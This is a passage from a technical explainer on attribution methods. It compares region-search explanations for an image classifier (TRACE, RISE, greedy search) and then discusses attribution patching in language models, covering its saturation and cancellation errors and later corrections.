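1. Choose 32 random sets of eight regions and run the network on each.
2. Keep the seven sets with the highest class probability.
3. Make the regions in those sets more likely to be chosen next time.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best set found.

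This takes about 160 forward passes. If 1% of all sets are nearly as good as the best one, 160 random tries have an 80% chance of finding at least one of them, and the adjustment in step 3 should improve on that. The result can serve as an explanation by itself or as the starting point for a greedy search that ranks the remaining regions.

Gu and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet-101, using photographs it classified correctly. The insertion score is the average class probability as regions are added in ranked order, and the deletion score is the average as they are removed:

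| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

The plain gradient does far worse than the search methods, partly because the test favours them. The greedy search chooses each region to raise the same probability that the insertion score measures, whereas a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the complete photograph. Starting from TRACE improved insertion only slightly and made deletion a little worse, but it reduced the computation to about 3,730 forward passes.

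Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct wrong answers from two models that answer questions about images. Showing each model only the selected regions corrected 94% of one model's errors and 96% of the other's. This is useful for repairing answers but weaker as an explanation. Because the search looked for regions that produce the right answer, its success shows that such regions exist but does not show that the hidden parts caused the original mistake.

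### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models also choose between running many real interventions and computing a gradient, which takes less compute. They often want to know which internal components, such as individual neurons, produce a particular answer. Activation patching tests this directly. For example, researchers might run a model on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and replace one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about Beijing. The neuron's effect is the resulting change in the probability of "Spain".

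Each test takes a forward pass, and there can be an enormous number of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in the model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

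Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and M is the output of interest. The formula applies the Taylor approximation behind the saliency map to internal activations. Unlike a saliency map, it multiplies the gradient by a specific change, so researchers can check the estimate by making that change.

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the estimate misses important components. One is saturation in the model's attention layers, which use a softmax to set the weight on each earlier token. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. If the sigmoid's input falls from 6 to −2, the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, but extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a drop of only 0.02. The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers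 it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1, but overestimating the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total almost zero.

Kramár and colleagues' improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time to deal with cancellation. They then actually patch the highest-ranked components, which exposes those with overestimated effects. This check misses components that the gradient wrongly ranks low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. In their tests, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, even the original version found the important components with fewer passes than the other fast methods they tried.

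Later measurements show that the estimates can still be far off. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared them with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order Taylor term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. These are some of the results:

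| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works very well on some tasks, but it made one estimate much worse and hardly helped with factual recall, where the errors were largest. Integrated gradients with ten points between the two activations still left an error of 63.9% on factual recall. That method should be exact with enough points, so either the output changes very abruptly between the two activations or something else contributes to the error.

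The second-order correction would not help with saliency maps for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

A correction based on real measurements doesn't have this limitation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patch a small, representative sample of components, take the median error and add it to all the estimates they haven't checked. They use the remaining run time to patch the components with the largest estimates. For Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same run time.

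One could try something similar with a photograph by slightly darkening randomly chosen regions and comparing each change in the score with the change the gradient predicts. If the predictions are poor even for slight darkening, the map is unlikely to predict the effect of removing a region entirely.
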